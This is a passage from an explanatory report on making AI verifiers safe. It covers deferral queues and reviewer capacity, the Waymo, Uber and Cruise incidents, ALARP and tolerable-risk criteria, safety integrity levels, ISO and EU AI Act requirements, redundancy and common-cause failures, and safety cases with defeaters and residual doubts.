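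A milder approach is to show the verifier's opinion only when it is reliable. Hall (2026) describes a mammogram system in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* that marks the AI's result as a reliable positive, a reliable negative or uncertain, and suggests that radiologists rely on their own judgement when it is uncertain. Sensitivity was 93% or 95% (the article gives both), compared with 73.3% for standard AI and 61.7% for unassisted reading. Specificity and the overall ability to separate cancers from healthy cases did not differ significantly from unassisted reading, so the system may have worked partly by making radiologists more willing to call a mammogram suspicious.

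Training may help too. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, an abstention raised the rate of missed treatments by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools at work, but by only 2 points among those who had. The experienced group also included more physicians and older clinicians, so experience may not explain the difference.

### When the queue exceeds its capacity

Reviewers who are accurate when they have enough time may not have it if the verifier defers too many cases. Suppose a verifier checks 5,000 cases a day and defers 2% of them, or 100, to reviewers who can handle 200 a day. If a change in the cases or a more cautious threshold raises deferrals to 10%, or 500 a day, the backlog grows by 300 cases a day. After five days the backlog is 1,500 cases, so a new case waits seven and a half days for review, and after ten days the wait is fifteen days.

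These reviewers can sustain a deferral rate of at most 4%. To clear all 500 cases in the same working hours, they would have to spend 60% less time on each. Whether that is better than reviewing fewer cases depends on how much accuracy they lose.

Suppose the verifier would be wrong on 30% of the 200 most doubtful cases and on 10% of the other 300. Suppose also that reviewers are wrong on 5% of cases when they take their time and on 15% when they hurry.

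| Policy for the 500 cases | Errors per day |
|---|---|
| The verifier decides them all | 90 |
| Reviewers hurry through them all | 75 |
| Reviewers take their time over 200, and the verifier decides the rest | 40 |
| Enough reviewers to take their time over all 500 | 25 |

With a fixed number of reviewers, limiting their caseload almost halves the errors compared with rushing them through every case. Reviewers should take the cases where they improve most on the verifier's decisions, which are not always the cases where it is least confident. If a wrong acceptance could kill someone, letting the verifier decide the 300 cases they don't review may be unacceptable. The system then has to block those cases until a reviewer is free, and the operator has to count the harm caused by the delay.

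Better deferral methods can shorten the queue. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) compared two ways of deciding which chest X-rays to defer when looking for fluid around the lungs. Both achieved the same F1 score, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, but one deferred 69% of patients and the other 36%. At 5,000 cases a day, the first would send 3,450 for review and the second 1,800.

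The next decision-maker can also be another model. *ConfTriage* (2026) uses a language model to assess lung nodules and sends uncertain cases to a specialised image classifier. For glaucoma, *MPD²-Router* (2026) chooses which human expert should receive each deferred case.

### Deferrals that arrive together

An average deferral rate of 2% seems to leave plenty of spare capacity in this example. If each case were deferred independently, the daily number of deferrals would average 100 with a standard deviation of about 10, so the reviewers would practically never receive more than 200 cases in a day.

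But deferrals often have a common cause, such as a new scanner, a software update or bad weather. Suppose the verifier defers 20% of cases on one day in twenty, and about 1% on the other days. The average is still 2%, but 1,000 deferred cases arrive on the bad day. The reviewers finish 200 of them that day and need more than five further days to clear the rest, even though few new cases arrive. At least 40% of all deferred cases wait until another day, although the reviewers can handle twice the average daily number.

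A power cut on 20 December 2025 affected roughly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out of action. Waymo says its driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and they sent so many requests at around the same time that a backlog formed and some taxis waited in the road for an answer. The stationary taxis added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service that evening.

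Waymo said that it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment and was now adapting them to the size of its fleet. It planned to send cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This would give the verifier a fact it had lacked, so that it could abstain less often. The alternative was to hire enough staff for the worst day, but most of them would have had little to do on other days.

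For capacity planning, the busiest hour therefore matters more than the average day. An operator can estimate the load in that hour by identifying a single event that would make many cases uncertain at once and simulating it. The operator also needs to decide in advance what the system should do with cases that nobody can review in time.

### When waiting is dangerous

A car that stops at a dark junction is a nuisance and sometimes obstructs others. At higher speeds, even a brief wait can be fatal. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in automated mode hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings on the crash in 2019.

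The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact.

Uber's engineers had added a rule called "action suppression" because false alarms could make the car brake hard. The rule held back emergency braking for one second while the system verified the hazard or the human operator took over. In this report's terms, the system abstained on the decision to brake, and its default was to keep driving. At about 43 miles an hour, the car covered about 19 metres in that second. The software then calculated that even maximum braking could not prevent the collision, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the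 car gently. The car hit at 39 miles an hour, 0.2 seconds later. Braking hard at once would at least have reduced the speed of the impact.

The deferral also failed because the operator was not watching the road. The NTSB gave the probable cause as her distraction by her mobile phone throughout the trip. It also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about "automation complacency", the loss of attention in people who monitor a machine that usually works. The alert came too late for even an attentive person to prevent the crash.

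Reducing false alarms was a reasonable aim, since a car that brakes hard without cause may be hit from behind. But a fixed delay doesn't account for how much worse it is to hit someone than to brake unnecessarily. If hitting a pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary emergency stop, the car should brake whenever the chance that braking is needed exceeds about 0.1%. Taking a second to verify the hazard is worthwhile only if the car can still stop afterwards.

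Moving to a supposedly safe state can also cause harm. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over. The taxi then dragged the woman, who was underneath it, for about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to roughly 7 miles an hour. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. In November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change the software and acknowledged in its recall report to the federal road safety regulator that the car should have remained stationary.

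Pulling over is sensible after a minor side impact because it clears the road. In San Francisco it was the wrong fallback because it relied on the same mistaken account of the collision. Designers therefore need to check in advance whether a fallback is still safe if the system's account of the situation is wrong. Remaining stationary would have protected the pedestrian, but it would be dangerous on a railway crossing.

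## How do engineers decide that the remaining risk is acceptable?

As the Cruise crash showed, a fallback can cause harm, and often the only way to eliminate a machine's risk is not to run it. That can also cause harm, since patients who need an infusion pump would go without one. Engineers therefore start from a tolerable risk and design the system to stay below it. The International Electrotechnical Commission's overview of safety engineering (IEC, 2022) defines tolerable risk as the risk that people accept in a given context, judged by society's current values.

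### As low as reasonably practicable

British law requires employers to reduce risks as far as is "reasonably practicable". Specialists call this making a risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. *ALARP "at a glance"*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), takes its definition from Edwards v National Coal Board, a 1949 case about a mine. The Court of Appeal held that an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner may omit a precaution only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the risk and this sacrifice, with the risk insignificant in comparison.

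HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) places this test between two numerical bounds.

| One person's risk of death per year | How HSE regards it |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 (workers) or 1 in 10,000 (the public) | Unacceptable, except for some unusual groups of workers |
| Between that limit and 1 in a million | Tolerable if it is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

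For a major industrial site, HSE also treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. Society lives with a "tolerable" risk to secure some benefit, trusting that somebody keeps it under control. This differs from an "acceptable" risk, since not everyone would agree to take it.

HSE calls these figures guidelines and says the upper limits "rarely bite", because most British industries keep risks well below them and public concern often settles the matter first. It usually starts from good practice, meaning the precautions set out in official codes and recognised standards. It relies more on risk calculations where good practice is missing or inadequate, as may be the case for a new kind of AI verifier.

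HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* shows how to calculate what a company should spend to eliminate a risk. In its example, a chemical plant will run for another 25 years, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of an explosion each year.

| Casualties in an explosion | Value of preventing each one (2003) | Expected benefit over 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 deaths | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| 40 permanent injuries | £207,200 | £2,072 |
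| 100 serious injuries | £20,500 | £512 |
| 200 slight injuries | £300 | £15 |
| Total | | £9,283 |

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify spending up to £9,283, the value of the benefit. To apply the gross disproportion test, HSE multiplies the benefit by a "disproportion factor", which rises with the risk. HSE considers a factor above 10 unlikely in this case, so it might be reasonable to expect the company to spend up to about £93,000.

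The estimated frequency is the weak point because such explosions are rare. HSE warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. If the explosion is three times as likely as the company thinks, the limit rises to about £279,000. A company that turned down a £200,000 precaution would have to show that its original estimate was cautious.

A disproportion factor would also lower the threshold at which a verifier defers. In the earlier example, where an error is ten times as bad as an abstention, a factor of 10 would lower the threshold from a 10% chance of error to 1%.

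### Does the test put a price on life?

Economists say that counting a death as £1,336,800 puts a value on small reductions in risk for large numbers of people. Removing a 1 in 100,000 risk of death from 100,000 people prevents one death on average, so the figure amounts to about £13 per person. Many people object to the calculation because it seems to let a company decide that killing someone is cheaper than fitting a guard. Even a government that refuses to name a figure implies one whenever it pays for one safety measure and not another. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* argues that common values make these decisions more consistent, which means spending more on some risks and less on others.

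This is a good answer to the objection that the figure prices an identifiable person's life, but it doesn't address fairness, since the people at risk may not be the ones who profit. HSE's rules only partly address that problem. The upper limit is ten times stricter for the public than for workers, and a company can't use a cost-benefit analysis to justify an intolerable risk or escape a legal duty. It also can't use one to avoid good practice unless its alternative is clearly at least as effective.

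British officials are also arguing about how large the disproportion should be. According to the law firm Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, a judge in Quantum v Baker called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the statute, and a nuclear taskforce recommended in 2025 that the law require only what is proportionate. The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) also recommends that the government define tolerable risk rather than leave this to regulators. In March 2026 ministers told the UK Parliament that they would convene an expert panel on the question. They also plan to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, according to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*. Wangmo (2026) reports in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that some of the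 promised clarifications of risk were over 90 days late by the end of September.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has gone further, proposing to drop the rule that radiation exposure must be "as low as reasonably achievable" and adopt a "graded approach", while keeping the maximum doses (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety practice*). If those maximums constrain decisions as rarely as HSE's limits do, the rule it wants to drop has done more to reduce exposure than the maximums have.

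### Integrity levels

Once engineers know the tolerable risk, they can work out how reliable a protective function has to be. In an example from IEC, a hazard would kill someone about once in 10 years without protection. A safety function that fails one time in 80 reduces this to about once in 800 years. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, sorts such functions into four safety integrity levels. Its hourly failure rates for these levels, which Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* also lists, apply to functions in frequent or continuous use.

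| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ | 10 to 100 times |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ | 100 to 1,000 times |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

If the hazard in that example threatened a single worker, the risk would have to fall a hundredfold to reach HSE's upper limit of 1 in 1,000 per year. Reaching 1 in a million would take a 100,000-fold reduction, which is the top of level 4. Engineers usually spread such a large reduction over several protections.

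For a verifier, the chance of failing when needed is the share of unsafe decisions it accepts. FinVerify, the financial verifier described earlier, accepted 11% of the wrong answers, which falls just short of level 1. To show by testing alone that a verifier reaches level 3, an operator would have to run it on about 3,000 unsafe decisions without a false acceptance. Level 4 would require about 30,000. A continuously running function is even harder to test, because showing that it has fewer than 10⁻⁸ failures per hour takes about 300 million hours, or 34,000 years, without a failure.

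IEC 61508 also prescribes how engineers develop a system, so a low measured failure rate alone doesn't qualify it for a safety integrity level. Hardware wears out more or less at random, but a software fault causes the same failure whenever the same conditions recur. IEC cites an HSE study of 34 incidents involving control systems. The main cause was a faulty specification in 44% of them, design or implementation in 15%, and installation in 6%, so about two thirds of the failures were built in before anyone switched the system on. The standard therefore requires stricter specification, review and testing at higher levels. These requirements suit neural networks poorly, because nobody can specify in advance how a network should respond to every image.

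### Medical devices and vehicles

ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, requires the manufacturer to write down its own criteria for acceptable risk before it evaluates the device. The standard sets no numerical limit. The manufacturer must first try to make the design safe, then add protective measures, and rely on warnings and training only for the risk that is left. If a residual risk fails the criteria and further reduction is not practicable, the manufacturer may accept the risk only with evidence that the medical benefit outweighs it.

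The manufacturer must then judge all the residual risks together. An infusion pump might have 200 hazards, each with a 1 in a million chance per year of killing the patient. Each looks negligible, but together they come to about 1 in 5,000 per year. The standard also requires the manufacturer to tell users about significant residual risks and to keep collecting information after the device goes on sale.

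ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers harm that occurs even though nothing has broken. For example, a camera may work as its designers intended and still fail to show a pedestrian against a low sun. The standard divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. Engineers deal with the known hazardous scenarios by changing the design or restricting where the car may drive. They search for unknown ones with simulations and long road tests, and release the car only when they have evidence that the remaining risk from both kinds meets criteria they set beforehand.

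Engineers can estimate the risk from scenarios nobody has thought of by counting failures without asking what caused them. If the criterion is fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, the 3/*r* rule requires about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. Another approach, the Good–Turing estimate, uses the number of scenario types seen exactly once to estimate how often new types will appear. Suppose a test fleet drives for 10,000 hours, engineers assign each hour to one type of scenario, and 50 types occur only once. About 50/10,000 of future hours, or 0.5%, should then involve a type the fleet has never encountered. The estimate assumes that future roads resemble the tested ones, and it does not measure how dangerous the new scenarios will be.

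ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends ISO 21448 and the main standard on faults in vehicles to components built with AI. Engineers start from the risk of the whole vehicle, derive requirements for the AI component and its training data, and then argue from evidence that the remaining errors are tolerable. For example, a detector that misses a pedestrian in 1% of images may be good enough if the car needs to detect the pedestrian in only one of ten images. But if all ten show the pedestrian against the same low sun, the detector may miss the pedestrian in every one.

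### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

EU law imposes a similar duty on providers of "high-risk" AI systems. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, a provider must run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, must be "judged to be acceptable". The provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, control those it can't eliminate, and give users information and, where appropriate, training. It must also test the system before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance.

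Article 9 contains no figure for acceptable risk and no equivalent of the gross disproportion test. A provider could set its threshold at a selective risk of 1% or 0.01%, but would have to defend the choice as appropriate to the system's purpose. The article covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information.

As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026, mainly because the supporting standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval under EU law, such as many medical devices. A model of AI system already on the market by the relevant date can generally stay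 on sale without meeting these duties until its design changes significantly.

Article 9 does not cover some obvious safety-critical products, including cars and aircraft. These have their own EU safety laws, and legislators are to add the AI requirements to those laws. The 2026 regulation treats machinery the same way, and the Commission must add matching AI requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028.

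### Margins, operating limits and layers

Engineers meet a risk target partly by leaving room for what they don't know. When HSE set limits for workers' exposure to chemicals, it took the highest level at which studies had found no harm and applied an "uncertainty factor" to get a stricter limit. Some substances, including certain causes of cancer, have no identifiable safe level to start from. For those, HSE set the maximum at the level the most difficult workplaces could reasonably achieve, and employers had to go below it wherever practicable.

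A margin gives a verifier a range of cases in which to abstain. The imaginary drug has a limit of 10 milligrams per kilogram. If a child's recorded weight is 20 kilograms but the true weight could be anywhere from 18 to 22, the true limit is between 180 and 220 milligrams. A verifier that uses this margin accepts orders up to 180 milligrams, rejects those above 220, and abstains on those in between, requesting a new weight.

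Designers can also restrict the conditions in which a system may operate. The verifier in an earlier example was wrong on 0.05% of routine cases and 5% of unusual ones, which made up 1% of its verdicts. Barring it from unusual cases would cut its error rate from 0.1% to 0.05%, but this requires a monitor that detects them. If the monitor catches only 90% of them, the error rate is about 0.055%, which is still most of the benefit. Somebody must still decide the barred cases, and a monitor trained on the same data as the verifier may miss the same unusual cases.

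Layered protection puts several barriers between a hazard and the harm it could cause. On an oil platform, one system may shut a valve when the pressure rises, a relief valve may open if that fails, and detectors may raise the alarm if gas escapes. If two barriers each fail on 1 demand in 100 and their failures are independent, both fail on 1 demand in 10,000. Norwegian regulations require "sufficient independence between barriers" wherever a platform needs more than one, as Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) explain in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*.

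### A simple controller that can take over

The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, adds a safety layer that lets engineers use a controller they can't verify. A complex controller, which today might be a neural network, runs the machine in normal conditions, while a much simpler one that engineers can analyse thoroughly stands by. A decision module monitors the machine and switches to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state from which that controller can't recover.

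Suppose a driverless shuttle travels at 20 metres per second, and its simple controller can only brake, at 5 metres per second squared. Stopping takes *v*²/(2*a*) = 400/10 = 40 metres. If the module checks every 0.1 seconds and the brakes need 0.2 seconds to respond, the shuttle may travel another 6 metres before it starts to slow. The module must switch to the simple controller when an obstacle is 46 metres away, or slightly sooner if the neural network might be accelerating the shuttle. The shuttle can then stop in time, however badly the network steers or accelerates before the switch.

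Engineers have to prove less this way, but they still have to trust the simple controller, the switch, the sensors and the model of the brakes. If a wet road halves the braking force, stopping takes 80 metres, and a module that assumes a dry road will switch 40 metres too late. A module that always assumes a wet road would be safe in both conditions but would interrupt the complex controller much more often. The design also fails if no sensor detects the obstacle, or if the machine has no safe state.

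Aircraft engineers call this approach run-time assurance. ASTM F3269, a standard practice for aircraft systems with complex functions, describes a safety monitor that checks whether the aircraft is staying within set bounds and a switch that hands control to one or more recovery functions if it is not. The US Air Force uses the same principle in F-16 fighters to prevent crashes into the ground. A computer compares the predicted flight path with the terrain and pulls the aircraft up at the last moment if the pilot does not. Waiting that long keeps needless interventions rare; pilots would otherwise want to turn the system off.

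### Voting in shutdown systems

Chemical plants and power stations often have several sensors that can each signal for a shutdown, or "trip". Suppose each channel (a sensor with its own electronics) misses 1% of real dangers and signals for a needless trip in 1% of safe situations. For a verifier, these errors are called false acceptances and false rejections, respectively.

The designer of a two-channel system must choose how many channels have to agree before the plant trips. In a one-out-of-two system, either channel can trip the plant. The system misses a danger only if both channels miss it, with probability 0.01² = 0.01%, but it trips needlessly if either channel gives a false alarm, with probability 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%. A two-out-of-two system trips only when both channels signal a danger, which swaps the two probabilities. In either system, adding the second channel reduces one error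 rate a hundredfold and nearly doubles the other.

A two-out-of-three system follows the majority. It goes wrong only if at least two channels do, with probability

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.0298%,

and this holds for both kinds of error. Both fall by a factor of about 34 compared with a single channel, so the plant becomes safer and also shuts down less often for no reason.

One-out-of-two voting still misses fewer dangers than two-out-of-three. But if one situation in a thousand is dangerous, one-out-of-two is the better choice only when a missed danger is more than about 99,000 times as bad as a needless trip. In most plants, the third channel is probably worth paying for.

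### Failures with a common cause

These calculations assume that the channels fail independently, but one badly written maintenance procedure can put every sensor out of adjustment, and one cold night can freeze them all. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The widely used beta-factor model assumes that a share β of each channel's failures affects all the channels at once. The table shows the effect if β is 10% for both kinds of error.

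| Arrangement | Misses, independent | Needless trips, independent | Misses, 10% shared | Needless trips, 10% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| One out of two | 0.01% | 1.99% | 0.11% | 1.89% |
| Two out of two | 1.99% | 0.01% | 1.89% | 0.11% |
| Two out of three | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.12% | 0.12% |

Two-out-of-three voting now reduces both error rates about eightfold instead of 34-fold. More channels would barely help, because all the channels would still miss the same 0.1% of dangers. At a β of 100%, all four rows would read 1%. The safety consultancy exida points out, and the table also shows, that shared failures even slightly reduce needless trips in a one-out-of-two system, because two simultaneous false alarms cause only one shutdown.

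Many sensor faults stay hidden until the next test, so the chance of missing a danger also depends on how often staff test the channels. exida gives the average chance that a one-out-of-two system fails when needed as

(λ_N · *T*)²/3 + λ_C · *T*/2,

where *T* is the time between tests, λ_N is each channel's rate of independent faults and λ_C is the rate of shared ones. If each channel develops a hidden fault once in 50 years, 10% of faults are shared and tests are annual, the result is 0.011% + 0.1%, or about 0.11%. Adding a third channel that can trip the plant by itself would lower this only to 0.10%, whereas testing twice a year would lower it to 0.05%. Testing helps only with faults that the test can reveal, which excludes many design errors.

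Hauge and colleagues measured β by reviewing about 12,000 maintenance reports from six oil and gas installations. They recommended values between 11% and 20%, depending on the equipment, where an industry handbook had assumed 5% to 7%. For shutdown valves, they recommended 12% instead of 5%. In the formula above, that change raises the chance of failure from 0.06% to 0.13%, which moves the pair of valves from the integrity level 3 range to the level 2 range. The number of shared failures varied greatly between installations, so an average may be badly wrong for any one of them.

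Software can be worse in this respect. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) describes a common-cause failure as needing both a shared cause and a mechanism that couples the components. Two copies of one program that receive the same data have both, so a bug that makes one copy fail will make the other fail too. Running one AI model three times and taking a majority vote is therefore a poor substitute for two-out-of-three voting, and even models from different developers can share many of their errors. Channels that draw on different evidence have fewer causes of failure in common. For example, a scale built into the bed and a verifier that reads a child's weight from the record are less likely to be wrong together than two language models reading the same record.

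## How does a safety case treat doubts that cannot be removed?

Redundant channels, margins and fallbacks lower a risk, but engineers also need grounds for believing that the risk is as low as they calculate. For very rare failures, testing alone can't provide those grounds.

### The limit of testing

US guidance for airliners requires catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the whole life of all aircraft of a type. As Bloomfield and Rushby explain in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), those aircraft may together make up to a billion flights averaging about 90 minutes, so the failure rate has to be around one in a billion hours or lower. If a system runs for *n* hours without failing and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance that it will run for another *n* hours without failing is only about 50%. Even a 50% chance of a billion failure-free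 hours would therefore take a billion hours of testing, or about 115,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take more than a century. (The zero-error bound, at 95% confidence, triples these times.)

In the early 1990s, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical methods can't establish such low failure rates. Running several separately written versions of a program doesn't avoid the problem, because the versions can fail together. Showing that they do so rarely enough would take as much testing as showing that a single program meets the target. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, found that the most demanding requirements are often near or beyond the limit of what engineers can achieve, and even more often near or beyond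 the limit of what they can demonstrate.

### What else can carry the argument

Regulators must rely on more than tests to certify airliners. A proof can rule out whole classes of error if its assumptions hold. A simple design lets reviewers examine everything the program can do. Years of operation in similar conditions provide far more hours of evidence than a test laboratory could. Together, this evidence can justify believing, before testing starts, that the software probably has no critical faults.

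Conservative Bayesian inference combines that prior belief with test results and assumes the worst about everything else. Let *P* be the prior probability that the software has no critical fault and so never fails critically. If it does have one, let *x* be the chance that it would still survive *n* hours of testing. Once it has survived them, the chance that it will survive another *k* · *n* hours is

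(*P* + (1 − *P*) · *x*^(*k* + 1)) / (*P* + (1 − *P*) · *x*).

Nobody knows *x*, so the method uses the value that gives the lowest answer. With *P* = 95% and *k* = 10, that value is about 0.78, which gives 96.4%. The reasoning that gave 50% for another *n* hours gives only 9% for another 10*n* hours.

Most of the 96.4% comes from the prior belief that the software has no critical fault. With a prior of 95%, the result would be at least 95% even without testing, because software with no critical fault survives for any length of time. With a prior of 50%, the same test gives only about 60%. The method therefore relies more on the 95% prior than on the tests, and somebody has to justify that prior.

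Bloomfield and Rushby add that a regulator doesn't need assurance for a fleet's whole life when it enters service. If 10,000 hours of testing support the first 100,000 hours of service, and those service hours pass without a critical failure, the combined 110,000 hours support the next 1.1 million. Five such steps take the total past a billion hours. The evidence is weakest for the first passengers, and the software and its conditions of use have to stay the same throughout.

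This form of the calculation suits a small program that compares a dose with a limit, but not a neural network whose tests show errors in 1% of its verdicts, because nobody can credibly start out 95% confident that the network has no faults. The safety case for such a verifier has to rely partly on safeguards around it, such as a rule limiting which decisions it may approve alone.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

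A safety case breaks a top claim, such as "this verifier is safe enough for this ward", into more specific claims until each one rests on evidence, such as a test report or a proof. The arguments are the reasoning steps that connect the claims to each other and to the evidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 requires every step of an argument to be deductive, meaning that if the subclaims are true, the claim above them must be true as well. If the subclaims only make the claim likely, the developers must add whatever is missing. Often this is a "side-claim", a condition on which the step depends. For example, an argument that a system is safe because it handles each of 12 hazards needs the side-claim that there are no other hazards.

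Developers must also separate what they measured from what they conclude. Suppose a hospital weighs 3,000 children twice on the same scale and gets matching results. The measured claim is that the weights match, while the useful claim is that they are correct. One way to judge how well evidence *E* supports a claim *C* is

log( P(*E* given *C*) / P(*E* given not-*C*) ).

A faulty scale would also give matching results, so the two probabilities are nearly equal and the logarithm is close to zero. If the second weighing used a different scale, a match would be much less likely if the weights were wrong, so the same result would be much stronger evidence.

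A defeater is a recorded reason why some part of the case might be wrong. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes three types. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim itself is false, such as a child whose recorded weight was wrong. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as that staff may have copied the second reading from the first. An undercutting defeater is a reason why the claim does not follow from the evidence, even if the evidence is accepted, such as that both readings came from a single scale.

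People who build a case for a system tend to notice what supports it. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) therefore recommends a systematic search for defeaters, documented in the same way as a search for hazards. Developers can also write a countercase, an argument that the top claim is false.

### When a doubt may stay

Once someone attaches a defeater to a claim, that claim and every claim that depends on it count as unsupported. An unsupported claim may be true or false, like a claim on which a verifier abstains. The developers then investigate the defeater. If they refute it, the claim regains its support, and the record stays in the case for later reviewers with the same worry. If they confirm it, they must change the argument or the system, unless the remaining risk is small enough to accept as a residual doubt.

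Bloomfield and Rushby consider a safety case finished when no credible new information would change the decision. Some doubts can remain. For each one, the developers have to consider how likely they are to be wrong in treating it as unimportant, and how bad the consequences could be. The combined risk must be below a threshold derived from criteria for tolerable risk.

Bloomfield and Rushby sort residual risks into four levels. A "significant" risk exceeds the threshold by itself, so the doubt can't remain. A "minor" risk is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it. Their example is a set of warnings from an automated code checker that people have to review by hand, where "10 might be OK, but not 100". A group of minor risks is "manageable" if its number and combined severity stay below the threshold. "Negligible" risks, such as warnings about coding style, don't matter even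 in large numbers. A finished case may contain only negligible risks and minor ones that are manageable.

This prevents developers from accepting 100 doubts one at a time without considering the total. But the levels depend on judgement, and a single optimistic assumption could make every doubt look smaller than it is.

### An example: the dose verifier

A hypothetical children's ward uses the verifier for the imaginary drug described earlier. The dose limit is 10 milligrams per kilogram, and the verifier abstains when a 10% error in the recorded weight could change its verdict. When it abstains, the dispensing cabinet stays locked until a nurse enters a new weight.

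The hospital's top claim is that, for non-urgent orders, at most 1 in 1,000 doses given exceeds the child's true limit. Three subclaims support it. A machine-checked proof supports the first, that the program compares doses with weights correctly. An audit supports the second, that a child's true weight is rarely more than 10% below the recorded one. Engineers have tested the third, that nobody can take the drug from the cabinet after an abstention without entering a new weight. A side-claim is that an overdose can't get through in any other way.

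Reviewers raise three defeaters:

| Defeater | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The record may contain no weight | Refuted, because the proof shows that the verifier then abstains |
| One clinic records weights in pounds | Confirmed, so the hospital changes the verifier to abstain unless the record states kilograms |
| The audit covered only day shifts | Confirmed, and accepted as a residual doubt |

The hospital can't accept the doubt about whether a weight was entered in pounds. If it was, a 20-kilogram child would appear in the record as 44, and the verifier would accept a dose of up to 396 milligrams, almost twice the true limit.

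The doubt about night shifts is smaller. In the audit, staff reweighed 3,000 children on a second scale and found no recorded weight that was too high by the critical amount, so the daytime error rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. Most orders are well under the limit, so the hospital estimates that only one in ten such errors would lead to an overdose. Night shifts do 10% of the weighing. Nobody has measured their error rate, but the senior nurse considers 1 in 50 pessimistic. At that rate, night errors would cause overdoses in 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.0002 of all doses, or 1 in 5,000.

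This is a fifth of what the top claim allows, and daytime errors use less than another tenth. The doubt can therefore stay, but four more of the same size would take the total over the limit. If the night error rate were 1 in 10, this doubt alone would use the whole allowance. Since a night audit would cost little, a reviewer could reasonably accept the doubt only until the hospital has done one.

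### Should confidence be a number?

The hospital put a number on one doubt. It is much harder to say how confident anyone should be in a whole argument, although the answer can greatly affect the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give the formula

*R* = *P* · *R*ok + (1 − *P*) · *R*not,

where *P* is the probability that the argument is correct, *R*ok is the risk if it is, and *R*not is the risk without it. Suppose an argument concludes that a machine has a 1 in a million chance per year of killing someone, and the chance would be 1 in 1,000 if the argument were wrong. At 95% confidence, the overall risk is about 51 in a million, roughly 50 times the stated figure. Bringing it down to 2 in a million takes 99.9% confidence.

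Numbers also make it easier to compare two arguments or decide where more evidence would help most. Words can hide disagreement, as when officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, according to an account Bloomfield and Rushby cite. But relying on numbers can also lead people to dismiss justified worries. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, engineers worried about its rubber seals in cold weather, while managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk.

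The NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway tested 12 methods for calculating confidence by altering the examples the methods' inventors had used, and found that every method could produce implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss three kinds of counterexample.

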